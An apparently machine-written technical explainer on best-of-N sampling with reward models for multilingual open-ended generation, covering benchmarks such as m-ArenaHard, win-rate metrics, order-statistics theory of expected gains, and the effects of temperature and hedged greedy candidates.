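# Best-of-N Sampling with a Reward Model for Multilingual Open-Ended Generation

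## What best-of-N selection is and how its results are measured

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually draws each token at random, with more weight on more likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore yield a good answer on one run and a weak one on the next. Best-of-N sampling takes advantage of this variation by drawing N answers to one prompt, scoring each, and returning the answer with the highest score. The language model does not change, so any improvement comes from using more computation on each prompt.

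Most research on the method covers English, and much of it covers mathematics and code. Much of the evidence for open-ended prompts in other languages comes from two papers. In *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) drew up to 100 answers per prompt from six models. In *When Life Gives You Samples*, Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025) mainly used five answers per prompt, which they considered a more realistic load for a large production system.

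### The procedure

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give a compact definition. For a prompt x:

1. The language model generates N answers, y₁ to y_N, independently of one another.
2. A reward model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, computes a score rᵢ = r(x, yᵢ) for each answer.
3. The system returns the answer with the largest rᵢ.

The N answers form the candidate pool. No answer depends on another, so a server with spare capacity can generate them all at once. Each additional answer tends to improve the result less than the one before, because a new answer matters only if it beats all the earlier ones.

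Best-of-N selection has several other names. Translation researchers often call it reranking. Khairi and colleagues list "rejection sampling" as another name, and Gupta and Srikumar call the method "repeated sampling" and the scoring model a "verifier". Statisticians use "rejection sampling" for a different procedure that accepts or discards each draw by a fixed rule, so readers cannot tell from the term alone which method a paper used.

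### Where the score comes from

Some tasks don't need a reward model to check answers. A marker can compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a programmer can run generated code against tests. The prompt "Is art useless?", from one of the benchmarks below, has no answer key, so selecting among five answers to it requires a score that stands in for a reader's preference.

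To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the better answer in each pair. They then train a language model that outputs one number instead of text, so that the marked answer scores higher. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

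L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected answer, the model implies a 73% chance that the chosen answer is better, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. This is why raw rewards for different prompts are not comparable, as Jacobson and colleagues point out. It is not a problem for best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) extend the argument to languages in *CroCo*, a paper on preference training. They used a reward model built on a multilingual language model but trained on English preferences to score 64 answers per prompt in several European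 languages. They hypothesized that the scale of the scores can vary between languages without harm, as long as the ranking within each language holds.

A prompted judge is a general language model given written instructions to assess answers, and software reads the verdict from the text it generates. In *JudgeArena*, an open-source framework for such evaluations (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), the judge scores each of two answers from 0 to 10. The framework converts the gap between the scores into a probability with σ(0.3 × gap), so scores of 8 and 6 become a 65% preference for the higher-scoring answer. It can also run each comparison in both orders, because an answer's position can affect the verdict.

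A judge could replace the reward model in step 2 by scoring the candidates one at a time. Khairi and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found it uncompetitive. They attributed this to poor calibration, meaning that the judge's scores for separate answers were not on a common scale. A judge is better suited to comparing two answers side by side, so studies of best-of-N usually use a reward model to select answers and a judge to evaluate the results.

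### One prompt and five candidates

Suppose a user asks, in Hindi, for a short paragraph on why nobody should keep both a cat and a bird. The system draws five answers, and the reward model gives them these scores:

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Best-of-N returns candidate 2. A native reader who sees all five prefers candidate 4, perhaps because candidate 2 reads like a translation from English.

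Best-of-N selection chooses an answer by a utility metric, here the reward, and the result is later assessed by an evaluation metric, here the reader's preference. The selected answer has the highest reward in the pool, so its reward cannot be below the pool's average. The pool averages 0.46 and the returned answer scores 1.1, but the maximum would exceed the average even if the reward model could not process Hindi. A rising reward is therefore not evidence of better answers, and where the two metrics diverge, a larger N can raise the reward while the reader's preference stalls or falls.

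The disagreement in the example is also smaller than it looks. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.2 between candidates 2 and 4 implies only a 55% chance that candidate 2 is better, while the gap of 1.5 between candidates 2 and 3 implies an 82% chance. If the reader ranks candidate 2 second, the system has still returned a better answer than three of the five it could have picked at random.

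The most direct way to evaluate answers is to have people compare them. To evaluate the multilingual language model Aya, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (*Aya Model*, 2024) paid professional annotators in seven languages, including Hindi, to choose between two answers, with ties allowed but discouraged. They used the ratings partly to check whether a model judge agreed with people. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and both of the main best-of-N studies rely on model judges for open-ended prompts. Khairi and colleagues use GPT-4o, and Gupta and Srikumar use Gemini 2.0 Flash.

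A judge's verdict on a single pair of responses is weak evidence of which one people would prefer. Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement between judges and human voters on English prompts with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judges reached 0.17, and the researchers got only about 0.2 when they re-annotated 200 prompts by hand. In three of the languages they tested, they could not rule out that a judge was doing no better than chance. Judge-based results are therefore meaningful only when averaged over many prompts, and in some languages they may not be meaningful even then.

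### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | Prompts per language | Languages | Origin of the non-English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-ArenaHard | 500 | 23 | Google Translate, from English |
| m-ArenaHard v2.0 | 498 | 23 | Another machine translation system, from English |
| Aya Evaluation Suite, human-annotated | 250 | 7 | Written by proficient speakers |
| Aya Evaluation Suite, machine-translated | 200 | 101 | Machine translation, from English |
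| Aya Evaluation Suite, human-edited | 200 | 6 | Machine translation that professionals corrected |

Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) released m-ArenaHard alongside a family of multilingual models in *Aya Expanse*. According to its dataset card, m-ArenaHard is based on 500 challenging English queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Most of the queries are about programming or mathematics. For version 2.0, Khairi and colleagues took the 750 prompts of a newer English set, kept the 498 that a language detector labelled English, and translated them. Zhang and colleagues use version 2.1, which also has 498 prompts per language and covers coding, creative writing and mathematics.

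A Hindi result on m-ArenaHard measures how well a system answers, in Hindi, questions first asked in English, and provides little information about what Hindi speakers ask.

Only one of the three parts of the Aya Evaluation Suite comes closer to that. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) took that part's natively written prompts from contributors in English, Portuguese, Simplified Chinese, Standard Arabic, Telugu, Turkish and Yoruba. The other two parts are translated from Dolly, a set of English prompts by Databricks employees, after reviewers removed anything tied to a particular culture or place. Translation can also ruin a prompt. One Dolly question asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary", and the Spanish machine translation offered a choice between "discouraged" and "tired". One of the translated parts, in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish, was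 edited by humans to repair such errors.

This affects how to read the results of Gupta and Srikumar, who describe the suite as culturally grounded and report on nine languages. The natively written part has no Hindi or Russian prompts, so the prompts in those languages must be translations of Dolly. The Punjabi prompts were translated a second time, from the Hindi ones, using Google Translate, and Gupta and Srikumar corrected the output by hand.

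### Win rate and net win rate

The judge compares the selected answer with a baseline answer to the same prompt and records a win, a tie or a loss. The win rate W is the share of prompts won. The net win rate is W − L, where L is the share lost; Gupta and Srikumar call it "delta" and average it over languages. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) reports a Vietnamese comparison in which a model won 61.0% of the time, tied 4.0% and lost 35.0%, for a net win rate of +26.0 points.

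Win rates alone can mislead when ties are common. A system that wins 40% of comparisons and loses 20% beats its baseline, while one that wins 50% and loses 50% only matches it, despite having a higher win rate.

Other researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, give half credit for a tie. The Vietnamese result then becomes 63.0%, which is 13 points above parity, or half the net win rate. If S is the half-credit score, then W − L = 2S − 1, so for the same verdicts, a gain reported as "points above 50%" is always half as large as one reported as a net win rate.

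Sampling error is larger than it appears from many tables. With few ties and a result near parity, the standard error of a net win rate over 498 prompts is about 4.5 points, so a gain in one language has to reach roughly 9 points to be distinguishable from zero. With 200 prompts, the threshold is about 14 points. Averaging over languages reduces the error, but less than it would if each language had its own prompts instead of translations of the same ones.

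### Three baselines

The two best-of-N studies use three kinds of opponent between them.

Gupta and Srikumar compare the selected answer with a fresh random sample from the same model. With N = 1, the expected net win rate is zero because both answers are random samples. Any rise above zero is the effect of selection. The baseline is random, but in a pilot study this changed results by less than 2 points between runs.

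Khairi and colleagues use the greedy answer, which a model produces by always taking the most probable next token, as their baseline. They found that it was at least as good as the average random sample at every temperature they tried (temperature controls how random the samples are). This makes greedy the harder baseline to beat, although for open-ended prompts the finding rests on a reward model's scores, not readers' judgments.

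They also compare against a rival model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. This shows where a system stands among its competitors, but it can hide the effect of selection. In the cat-and-bird example, candidate 2 beats most random draws but loses to a greedy answer as good as candidate 4. It also loses to a rival whose answer is better than all five candidates, and choosing a different candidate would not have changed that result.

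Their own results for best-of-N with five samples on m-ArenaHard v2.0 show the size of the discrepancy. All figures are in percentage points, and the non-English rows are averages over six languages.

| Generating model | Gain over its own greedy answer | Greedy answer's win rate against Gemini | Rise in that win rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B, English | 19.6 | 20.8 | 7.6 |
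| Aya Expanse 8B, non-English | 16.3 | 25.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, English | 2.0 | 38.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, non-English | 5.9 | 42.1 | 6.0 |

Outside English, Aya Expanse appears to gain almost three times as much as Qwen3 from best-of-N selection when the selected answers are compared with the greedy answer. When they are compared with Gemini's answers, Aya Expanse's advantage over Qwen3 shrinks to less than a point.

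Gains over greedy and gains against Gemini differ partly because they are calculated differently. The gains over greedy appear to be wins minus losses, while the gains against Gemini are increases in plain win rate, which changes half as much when a loss becomes a win. A weak model's answers must also improve more before they start to change verdicts against a strong rival. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ignoring ties, a small improvement in Aya Expanse's non-English answers should look about 2.6 times larger against greedy than against Gemini, and the observed ratio is 2.4. For Qwen3, the predicted ratio is about 2 and the observed ratio is 1. No fixed conversion factor works for both models, so a gain of 16 points over greedy in one paper cannot be ranked against a gain over random samples, or over Gemini, in another.

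Results on benchmarks that share a name can also involve different opponents. In *JudgeArena* the default opponent is Aya Expanse 8B on the original m-ArenaHard and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash on version 2.0. Lushtaku and colleagues also warn of two problems with using any single fixed opponent. Judges' preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and a judge tends to favour its own output. This self-preference matters most when the opponent is a different model from the one being tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a reasonable judge for Gupta and Srikumar, because both answers in each comparison come from the same generator, but it would have been a poor choice for Khairi and colleagues, who used it as the opponent and GPT-4o as the judge.

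## How much N samples should gain in theory

The gain from best-of-N depends on how many answers the system draws, how much they differ in quality, and how well the reward model ranks them. A developer can use basic probability to estimate the expected gain from these three quantities before generating anything. The worked examples use simplified assumptions and are illustrations, not measurements.

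### When the reward model is also the judge

Suppose the reward model selects the answer and then also decides whether that answer beats a fresh sample from the same language model. There are N + 1 answers in all, the N candidates and the fresh sample. They come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh sample therefore comes top with probability 1/(N + 1). In every other case a candidate comes top, and best-of-N returns it. The selected answer wins with probability

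N/(N + 1),

which is 67% at N = 2, 83% at N = 5 and 91% at N = 10. As net win rates, these are 33, 67 and 82 points.

The argument depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it holds for any scoring scale and any language, even if the reward model scores answers at random.

Jacobson and colleagues reach the same result through percentiles. The percentile of an answer's score, among all the answers the model might give to that prompt, is the probability that it beats a fresh draw. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest of N such numbers averages N/(N + 1). Their version also gives the value of continuing. If the best answer so far has percentile u, then M more samples raise the expected percentile of the best answer by

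M/(M + 1) − u + u^(M+1)/(M + 1).

If the best of the first five answers is at the 60th percentile, sampling five more raises the best by 24 percentile points on average, compared with 0.6 points if it is already at the 95th.

Both arguments assume that no two scores are equal. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound in general, with a tie counting as half a win. In the paper's simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer is better. The selected answer then wins 73% of the time at N = 5, and more samples cannot raise this above 75%. If different answers always get different scores and no single answer has a probability above δ, the win rate falls short of N/(N + 1) by at most (N − 1)δ/2. A model almost never writes the same long paragraph twice, so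 N/(N + 1) is close to exact for open-ended prompts. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", most of the samples may be the same answer, and extra samples add little.

### How far the best score rises

A win rate measures how often the selected answer is better, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the gain, assume that the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, and rescale them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of the highest of N scores is then

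E[max] = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. In the integral, φ(x) accounts for one draw landing at x and Φ(x)^(N−1) for all the others landing below it. The factor N is there because any of the draws could be the highest. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version, which covers the second-highest draw, the third-highest and so on.

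The integral has no simple closed form, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference, lists exact values for up to 200 draws.

| N | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Share of the N = 40 value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 26% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 71% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 86% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 100% |

N = 5 gives about 54% of the gain at N = 40 with an eighth of the samples. Each further doubling of N adds slightly less than the one before: 0.38 from 5 to 10, 0.33 from 10 to 20, and 0.29 from 20 to 40. The common approximation √(2 ln N) is an upper bound and is far too high for these values of N, giving 1.79 at N = 5.

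### An imperfect reward model

So far the gain is in reward, and the reward model may be wrong about quality. The simplest way to add error is to assume that, among the answers to one prompt, reward and true quality are jointly normal. Let σ be the standard deviation of quality among those answers, and ρ the correlation between reward and quality. The quality of an answer is then

quality = average + ρσz + noise,

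where z is the standardised reward and the noise is independent of it. Selecting the highest reward raises the expected z from 0 to E[max]. It does nothing to the noise, which still averages zero. The expected gain in true quality is therefore

ρσ × E[max].

At every N, an imperfect reward model achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect one. For example, at ρ = 0.5 and N = 5, the gain is 0.58σ instead of 1.16σ. Because ρ scales the gain equally at every N, 54% of the N = 40 gain is still achieved by N = 5.

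σ and ρ both describe answers to the same prompt, and they can differ greatly from figures calculated across a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) analysed 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four comparable candidates for each. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference quality labels. Selection can exploit only the other 19%, which came from differences between answers to the same prompt. The judge, GPT-5, scored answers one at a time, as a reward model does. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels over the whole dataset, but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the higher figure came from the judge detecting which prompts get poor answers from every model, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

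The joint-normal model also gives the true win rate over a fresh sample. If the selected answer has standardised reward z, it wins with probability Φ(ρz/√(2 − ρ²)), and averaging over the possible values of z gives these illustrative results:

| N | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 66% | 73% | 83% |
| 10 | 63% | 71% | 80% | 91% |
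| 20 | 66% | 76% | 85% | 95% |
| 40 | 68% | 79% | 88% | 98% |

With ρ = 0.5 and five samples, the true win rate is about 66%, not 83%. A reward model with ρ = 0.3 needs 20 samples to reach about 66%.

Landesberg's results allow a rough check of the gain formula. He reports "recovery", the share of the gain from perfect selection that a judge actually achieves over random choice. If the formula is right, recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation. He tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

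| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The two columns agree to within six points for every judge, which is surprisingly close for such a simple model. In the main analysis, the judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. However, those candidates came from several systems, while best-of-N draws them all from one. In a pilot with several samples from a single generator, the judge recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The 2.2% is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts, but it comes from the setting closest to best-of-N.

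### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

Developers rarely know ρ for their reward model. What they usually have is its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. The joint-normal model connects the two. For two answers to one prompt, the difference in reward and the difference in quality also have correlation ρ. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. That probability is the pairwise accuracy, so

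ρ = sin(π(accuracy − 1/2)).

| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied ρ | 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Near chance, each five-point increase in accuracy raises the correlation by about 0.15, so a reward model that is right 60% of the time is about twice as useful for selection as one that is right 55% of the time.

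Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 75% in Spanish and 65% in Telugu, and that answers vary equally in quality in both languages. The correlations are then 0.71 and 0.45. Five samples in Spanish gain 0.71 × 1.16 = 0.82σ. To gain as much in Telugu, the expected maximum has to reach 0.82/0.45, or about 1.81, which takes about 18 samples. If the accuracy in Telugu were 60%, it would take more than 150. Making up for a less accurate reward model therefore takes many extra samples, and below a certain accuracy it becomes impractical.

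A wider spread of quality can also make up the difference, because the gain depends on the product ρσ. If Telugu answers varied 1.56 times as much in quality as Spanish ones, five samples would gain the same amount in both languages. A generator that is less reliable in Telugu could plausibly have a wider spread there, since some of its answers may be fluent and others clumsy. A developer can also partly control the spread through the sampling temperature.

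The calculation holds ρ fixed, which may be too pessimistic. If the reward model's errors have a constant absolute size, they matter less when the answers are further apart, so ρ rises with σ. A spread 1.29 times as wide would then be enough.

Win rates can hide the effect of spread. When the opponent is a fresh sample from the same model, its quality varies as much as the candidates' does, so σ cancels out and only ρ and N matter. Suppose the Telugu spread is 1.6 times the Spanish one and the correlations stay at 0.45 for Telugu and 0.71 for Spanish. With five samples, selection improves quality slightly more in Telugu, but the true win rate over a fresh sample is about 65% in Telugu and 73% in Spanish.

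### The greedy baseline

Without best-of-N, a system would often return the greedy answer rather than a random sample. The greedy answer can be better than the average sample, so the first part of any gain from selection may only make up for the quality lost by switching from greedy decoding to sampling.

If the greedy answer lies gσ above the average sample, the gain over greedy is

(ρ × E[max] − g)σ.

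For example, if g = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the selected answer is on average 0.02σ worse than greedy with N = 2 and 0.28σ better with N = 5. Selection matches greedy on average when E[max] = g/ρ, which is 0.6 here, so three samples are enough to do better than greedy.

With a weaker reward model, best-of-N needs many more samples to break even with greedy decoding. At ρ = 0.25 (58% accuracy), it needs six samples to beat greedy decoding. At ρ = 0.1 (53% accuracy), it is still worse at N = 40. Best-of-N can therefore be worse than greedy decoding in a language where the reward model is barely better than chance.

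The same offset lowers the win rate. If the greedy answer is 0.3σ above average on every prompt, the example with ρ = 0.5 and N = 5 gives a true win rate of about 62% over greedy, compared with 66% over a fresh sample. The net win rates are 24 and 33 points, although the selected answers are the same.

### Where the model breaks down

The most common mistake in practice is probably using an accuracy measured on the wrong pairs. Reward-model benchmarks often pair a good answer with a clearly worse one, while the answers in a best-of-N pool all come from one generator and tend to be close in quality. In Landesberg's data, the GPT-5 judge agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of pairs of similar answers, excluding ties. When he added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, agreement rose to 88.2%. The conversion formula converts 88.2% to a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation among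 similar answers was 0.27.

Even the 67.6% is misleading, because it leaves out ties. The judge used only about 20 distinct values on its 0 to 100 scale, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of the similar pairs. Without ties, the formula implies ρ = 0.53, about twice the measured correlation. Counting each tie as half right lowers the accuracy to 55.2% and implies ρ = 0.16, which is too low. The formula is therefore unreliable for a judge that scores on a coarse scale, though ties are less of a problem for a reward model that outputs a real number.

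The correlation can also vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose ρ is 0.7 on 80% of prompts and −0.3 on the other 20%, perhaps because the reward model prefers long answers and some users asked for short ones. The average ρ is 0.5, and the average gain at N = 5 is 0.58σ, the same as if ρ were 0.5 everywhere. But on the 20% of prompts where ρ is negative, selection lowers quality by 0.35σ, and drawing more samples makes those answers worse. Most evaluations report an average over prompts, which would not reveal this loss.

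Quality may not be normally distributed either. Two extreme cases show how much the shape matters, even with a perfect reward model:

- One answer in five is a failure and the rest are equally good. The chance that every candidate fails is 20% at N = 1, 4% at N = 2 and 0.03% at N = 5. Practically the whole gain arrives within the first few samples.
- One answer in 50 is excellent and the rest are equally ordinary. The pool contains an excellent answer 10% of the time at N = 5 and 55% of the time at N = 40. Only about 14% of the N = 40 gain has arrived by N = 5.

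The normal model's 54% lies between these. A strong generator in a high-resource language is probably closer to the first case, with mostly sound answers and occasional failures. A generator that only sometimes writes natural-sounding text in a language may be closer to the second.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve a different model, in which quality has a ceiling. Each answer is a number, and its error is the squared distance from the correct value. The generator is a regression whose outputs are normally distributed around its prediction. The reward model has its own estimate of the correct value and scores each output by its squared distance from that estimate. The system draws k outputs and picks one at random, with higher-reward outputs more likely to be chosen. Best-of-k is the limit in which it always picks the output with the highest reward.

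With a perfect reward model, the expected error in that limit falls as 1/k² once k is large, so doubling the samples cuts it to a quarter. If the outputs are centred on the correct value, the best of five removes about 92% of the error of a single sample. The joint-normal model has no ceiling, so its gains keep growing slowly with more samples. If the quality of answers to a prompt does have a ceiling, the curve should flatten sooner than the table of expected maxima suggests.

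The two models' predictions differ more when the reward model is wrong. In the joint-normal model, more samples help at least a little whenever ρ is positive. In Halder and Pehlevan's model, if the reward model's target is far from the correct value, the error can fall and then rise as samples are added, which gives a best finite k. This is because a larger pool is more likely to contain an output close to the wrong target, which is then selected. The more strictly the system favours the highest reward, the more accurate the reward model has to be for extra samples always to help, and best-of-N is the strictest case. Halder and Pehlevan saw a similar minimum when Llama 3 8B answered grade-school mathematics problems and a Mistral 7B model scored the answers, though they describe these experiments only as qualitative support. Neither the theory nor the experiments cover open-ended text.

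The joint-normal model rules out this kind of decline because it spreads the reward model's errors evenly over good and bad answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid that assumption. They use the pairwise error ε, the rate at which the reward model misranks two samples from the generator, to bound how far the true win rate of best-of-N can fall below that of a better model. The bound has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain the kind of answer the better model would give. The other grows in proportion to N × ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, because best-of-N can make any particular answer up to N times as likely. If the reward model's mistakes are concentrated among its highest scores, selection makes those mistaken answers more common. The bound describes the worst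 case, so actual losses may be smaller. They also prove that when N is well chosen, no other way of selecting from the same samples and scores can offer a substantially better guarantee.

The true win rate can fall as N grows even when the reward model is highly accurate. Suppose 1% of a model's Hindi answers switch into English halfway through. Readers rank these last, but the reward model scores them above all others and ranks the rest perfectly. Its pairwise accuracy is 98%, which the conversion formula turns into ρ = 0.998. The true win rate over a fresh sample is 79% at N = 5 and 82% at N = 10, but falls to 78% at N = 20 and 65% at N = 40. At N = 40, a third of the pools contain at least one flawed answer, and the system always returns a flawed answer from those pools.

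## Generating the candidates: temperature, the greedy answer and truncation

The spread of quality in the pool depends partly on the sampling settings, mainly temperature. A higher temperature makes the candidates more varied, which gives the reward model more to choose from, but it also lowers their average quality.

### What temperature does to an answer

At each step the language model gives every token v a raw score z_v, called a logit. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T before converting them to probabilities:

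P_T(v) = exp(z_v/T) / Σ_u exp(z_u/T).

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the likely tokens, higher values flatten the distribution, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long answer. Suppose that at every step of a Japanese answer the best token has a probability of 90%, an acceptable alternative has 9.9%, and a token from the wrong language has 0.1%. At T = 1, 39% of 500-token answers contain at least one wrong-language token. At T = 0.7, about 3% do. But the probability of the acceptable alternative also drops, from 9.9% to 4.1% per step, so the answers become more alike.

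### Temperature by language

Khairi and colleagues drew pools of five answers from Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen3 8B at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. They covered English, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Simplified Chinese and Spanish. For open-ended prompts, they scored every candidate with an in-house multilingual reward model and recorded the best, mean and worst score in each pool.

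The gap between the best and worst scores widened as the temperature rose. In English, the mean stayed fairly stable and the best score kept improving until close to T = 1. In Japanese, the mean fell at a lower temperature, and the best score also peaked at a lower temperature and then declined more steeply. All seven languages are well represented in training data, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about a language like Telugu, where the decline could plausibly start at an even lower temperature.

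Studies of single answers show the same pattern. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found that the model Command R mixed languages more often at higher temperatures. At T = 1, an average of 83.5% of its answers passed a word-level check for the wrong language, but only 72.0% did in Japanese and 69.5% in Chinese. In translation, *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) reports slightly better scores at T = 0 than at T = 1 for nearly all language pairs, and clearly worse scores at T = 1.5. *CrisiLangs* (2026), on multilingual crisis warnings, found that automatic scores rose steadily as the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2. The last two studies used metrics that compare an answer with a human reference, which tend to penalise unusual wording even when it is good.

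For best-of-N, the right temperature also depends on the reward model and on N. Suppose a higher temperature raises the standard deviation of quality from 0.5 to 0.6 points and lowers the average by 0.1. With five samples, a perfect selector gains 0.12 points from the wider spread (1.16 × 0.1), which just outweighs the loss. A reward model whose scores have a 0.5 correlation with quality gains only 0.06, so the returned answer gets worse. With 40 samples, the same reward model gains 0.11, which roughly offsets the loss. Lower temperatures are therefore better for small pools and weak reward models, even when the generator still produces good answers at high ones.

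### HOPE and RISK

To compare pools across tasks, Khairi and colleagues define two measures relative to the greedy answer ŷ. With y⁺ the best candidate in the pool and y⁻ the worst,

HOPE = (r(y⁺) − r(ŷ)) / r(ŷ) and RISK = (r(y⁻) − r(ŷ)) / r(ŷ).

The paper reports these values for Aya Expanse 8B on m-ArenaHard prompts. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the absolute value of RISK divided by HOPE.

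| Languages | Temperature | HOPE | RISK | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 | +30.6% | −41.8% | 1.37 |
| English | 0.7 | +38.8% | −51.5% | 1.33 |
| Non-English | 0.3 | +49.7% | −52.5% | 1.06 |
| Non-English | 0.7 | +55.5% | −65.3% | 1.18 |

Khairi and colleagues conclude that sampling can help more and hurt more in languages other than English. The percentages are weak support for this, because they are calculated by dividing by a reward score, whose zero point is arbitrary. If the greedy answer scores 1.0 and the best candidate 1.5, HOPE is 50%. Adding 10 to every score lowers HOPE to 4.5%. If the greedy answer scores below zero, an improvement gives a negative HOPE. This is a practical concern because the plotted reward scores run from about −1 to 2.

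A difference in greedy scores could explain the whole gap in HOPE at T = 0.7. If the greedy answer averaged 1.3 in English and 0.9 in other languages, the same 0.5-point improvement would be a relative gain of 38% in English and 56% in the others.

The ratio of RISK to HOPE is more informative because the greedy score largely cancels out. This ratio is lower outside English at both temperatures, meaning that the possible loss is smaller relative to the possible gain. But the ratio rises with temperature only outside English, which fits the finding that other languages are more sensitive to temperature.

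HOPE also reflects perfect selection, because the same reward model picks y⁺ and scores it. Selecting with a different reward model could at most match HOPE under the same scoring.

### Adding the greedy answer

The greedy answer is usually better than an average sample, so Khairi and colleagues propose including it among the candidates. In their method, hedged sampling, one candidate is the greedy answer and the other four are ordinary samples. If the samples are poor, the system can still return the greedy answer.

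They tested this on m-ArenaHard at T = 0.7 and averaged the results over both models. A judge chose the output by comparing candidates in pairs, so the results may not carry over to a reward model. Outside English, the net win rate over greedy was 1.73 points higher with hedging than with five ordinary samples. In an earlier preprint, Khairi and colleagues reported a gain of 2.2 points outside English and 2.4 in English. The standard error for one model in one language is about 6 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the 1.73-point gain would be about 2.5 points, so the true gain could be zero.

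The judge chose the greedy answer for about 35% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Khairi and colleagues take this as evidence that hedging improves the pool. But for those prompts, the system used five times the computation to return the answer that greedy decoding alone would have given.

Under the normal model, a possible reason for the small gain is that hedging replaces one random sample with the greedy answer. With perfect selection, this makes the best candidate worse on average if the greedy answer is only slightly better than the average sample. The best of five random samples is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, but this falls to 1.08 if one sample is replaced with a greedy answer 0.3 above the mean. The two pools break even when the greedy answer is about 0.7 above the mean. A perfect selector would then choose the greedy answer about a third of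 the time, close to the 35% observed.

Including the greedy answer among the candidates as a hedge is more useful when the reward model selects poorly. If the model picked at random, a greedy answer 0.3 standard deviations above average would raise expected quality by 0.06 standard deviations. Including it is therefore a safeguard with little downside in a language where nobody has tested the reward model.

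### Mixing temperatures

Each candidate can also be drawn at a different temperature, so that no single value has to suit every prompt. Khairi and colleagues picked five of their six temperatures at random for each pool. This gained 8.8 points in English and 1.4 points in other languages over sampling every candidate at 0.7, again with a judge selecting the output. They attribute the smaller gain in other languages to the greater risk of high temperatures there.

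The English figure is large but uncertain, since it rests on two models in one language and has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The comparison with hedging is also imperfect, because most of the mixed pools were hedged too. The six temperatures include 0, so a random choice of five includes the greedy answer in five pools out of six.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) provide much more data on mixed temperatures in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, although their tasks have checkable answers. They tested four models, including Qwen3 8B, on code, mathematics and questions about what story characters believe. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They counted a pool as a success if any answer in it was correct, which is equivalent to assuming a selector that always picks a correct answer when there is one.

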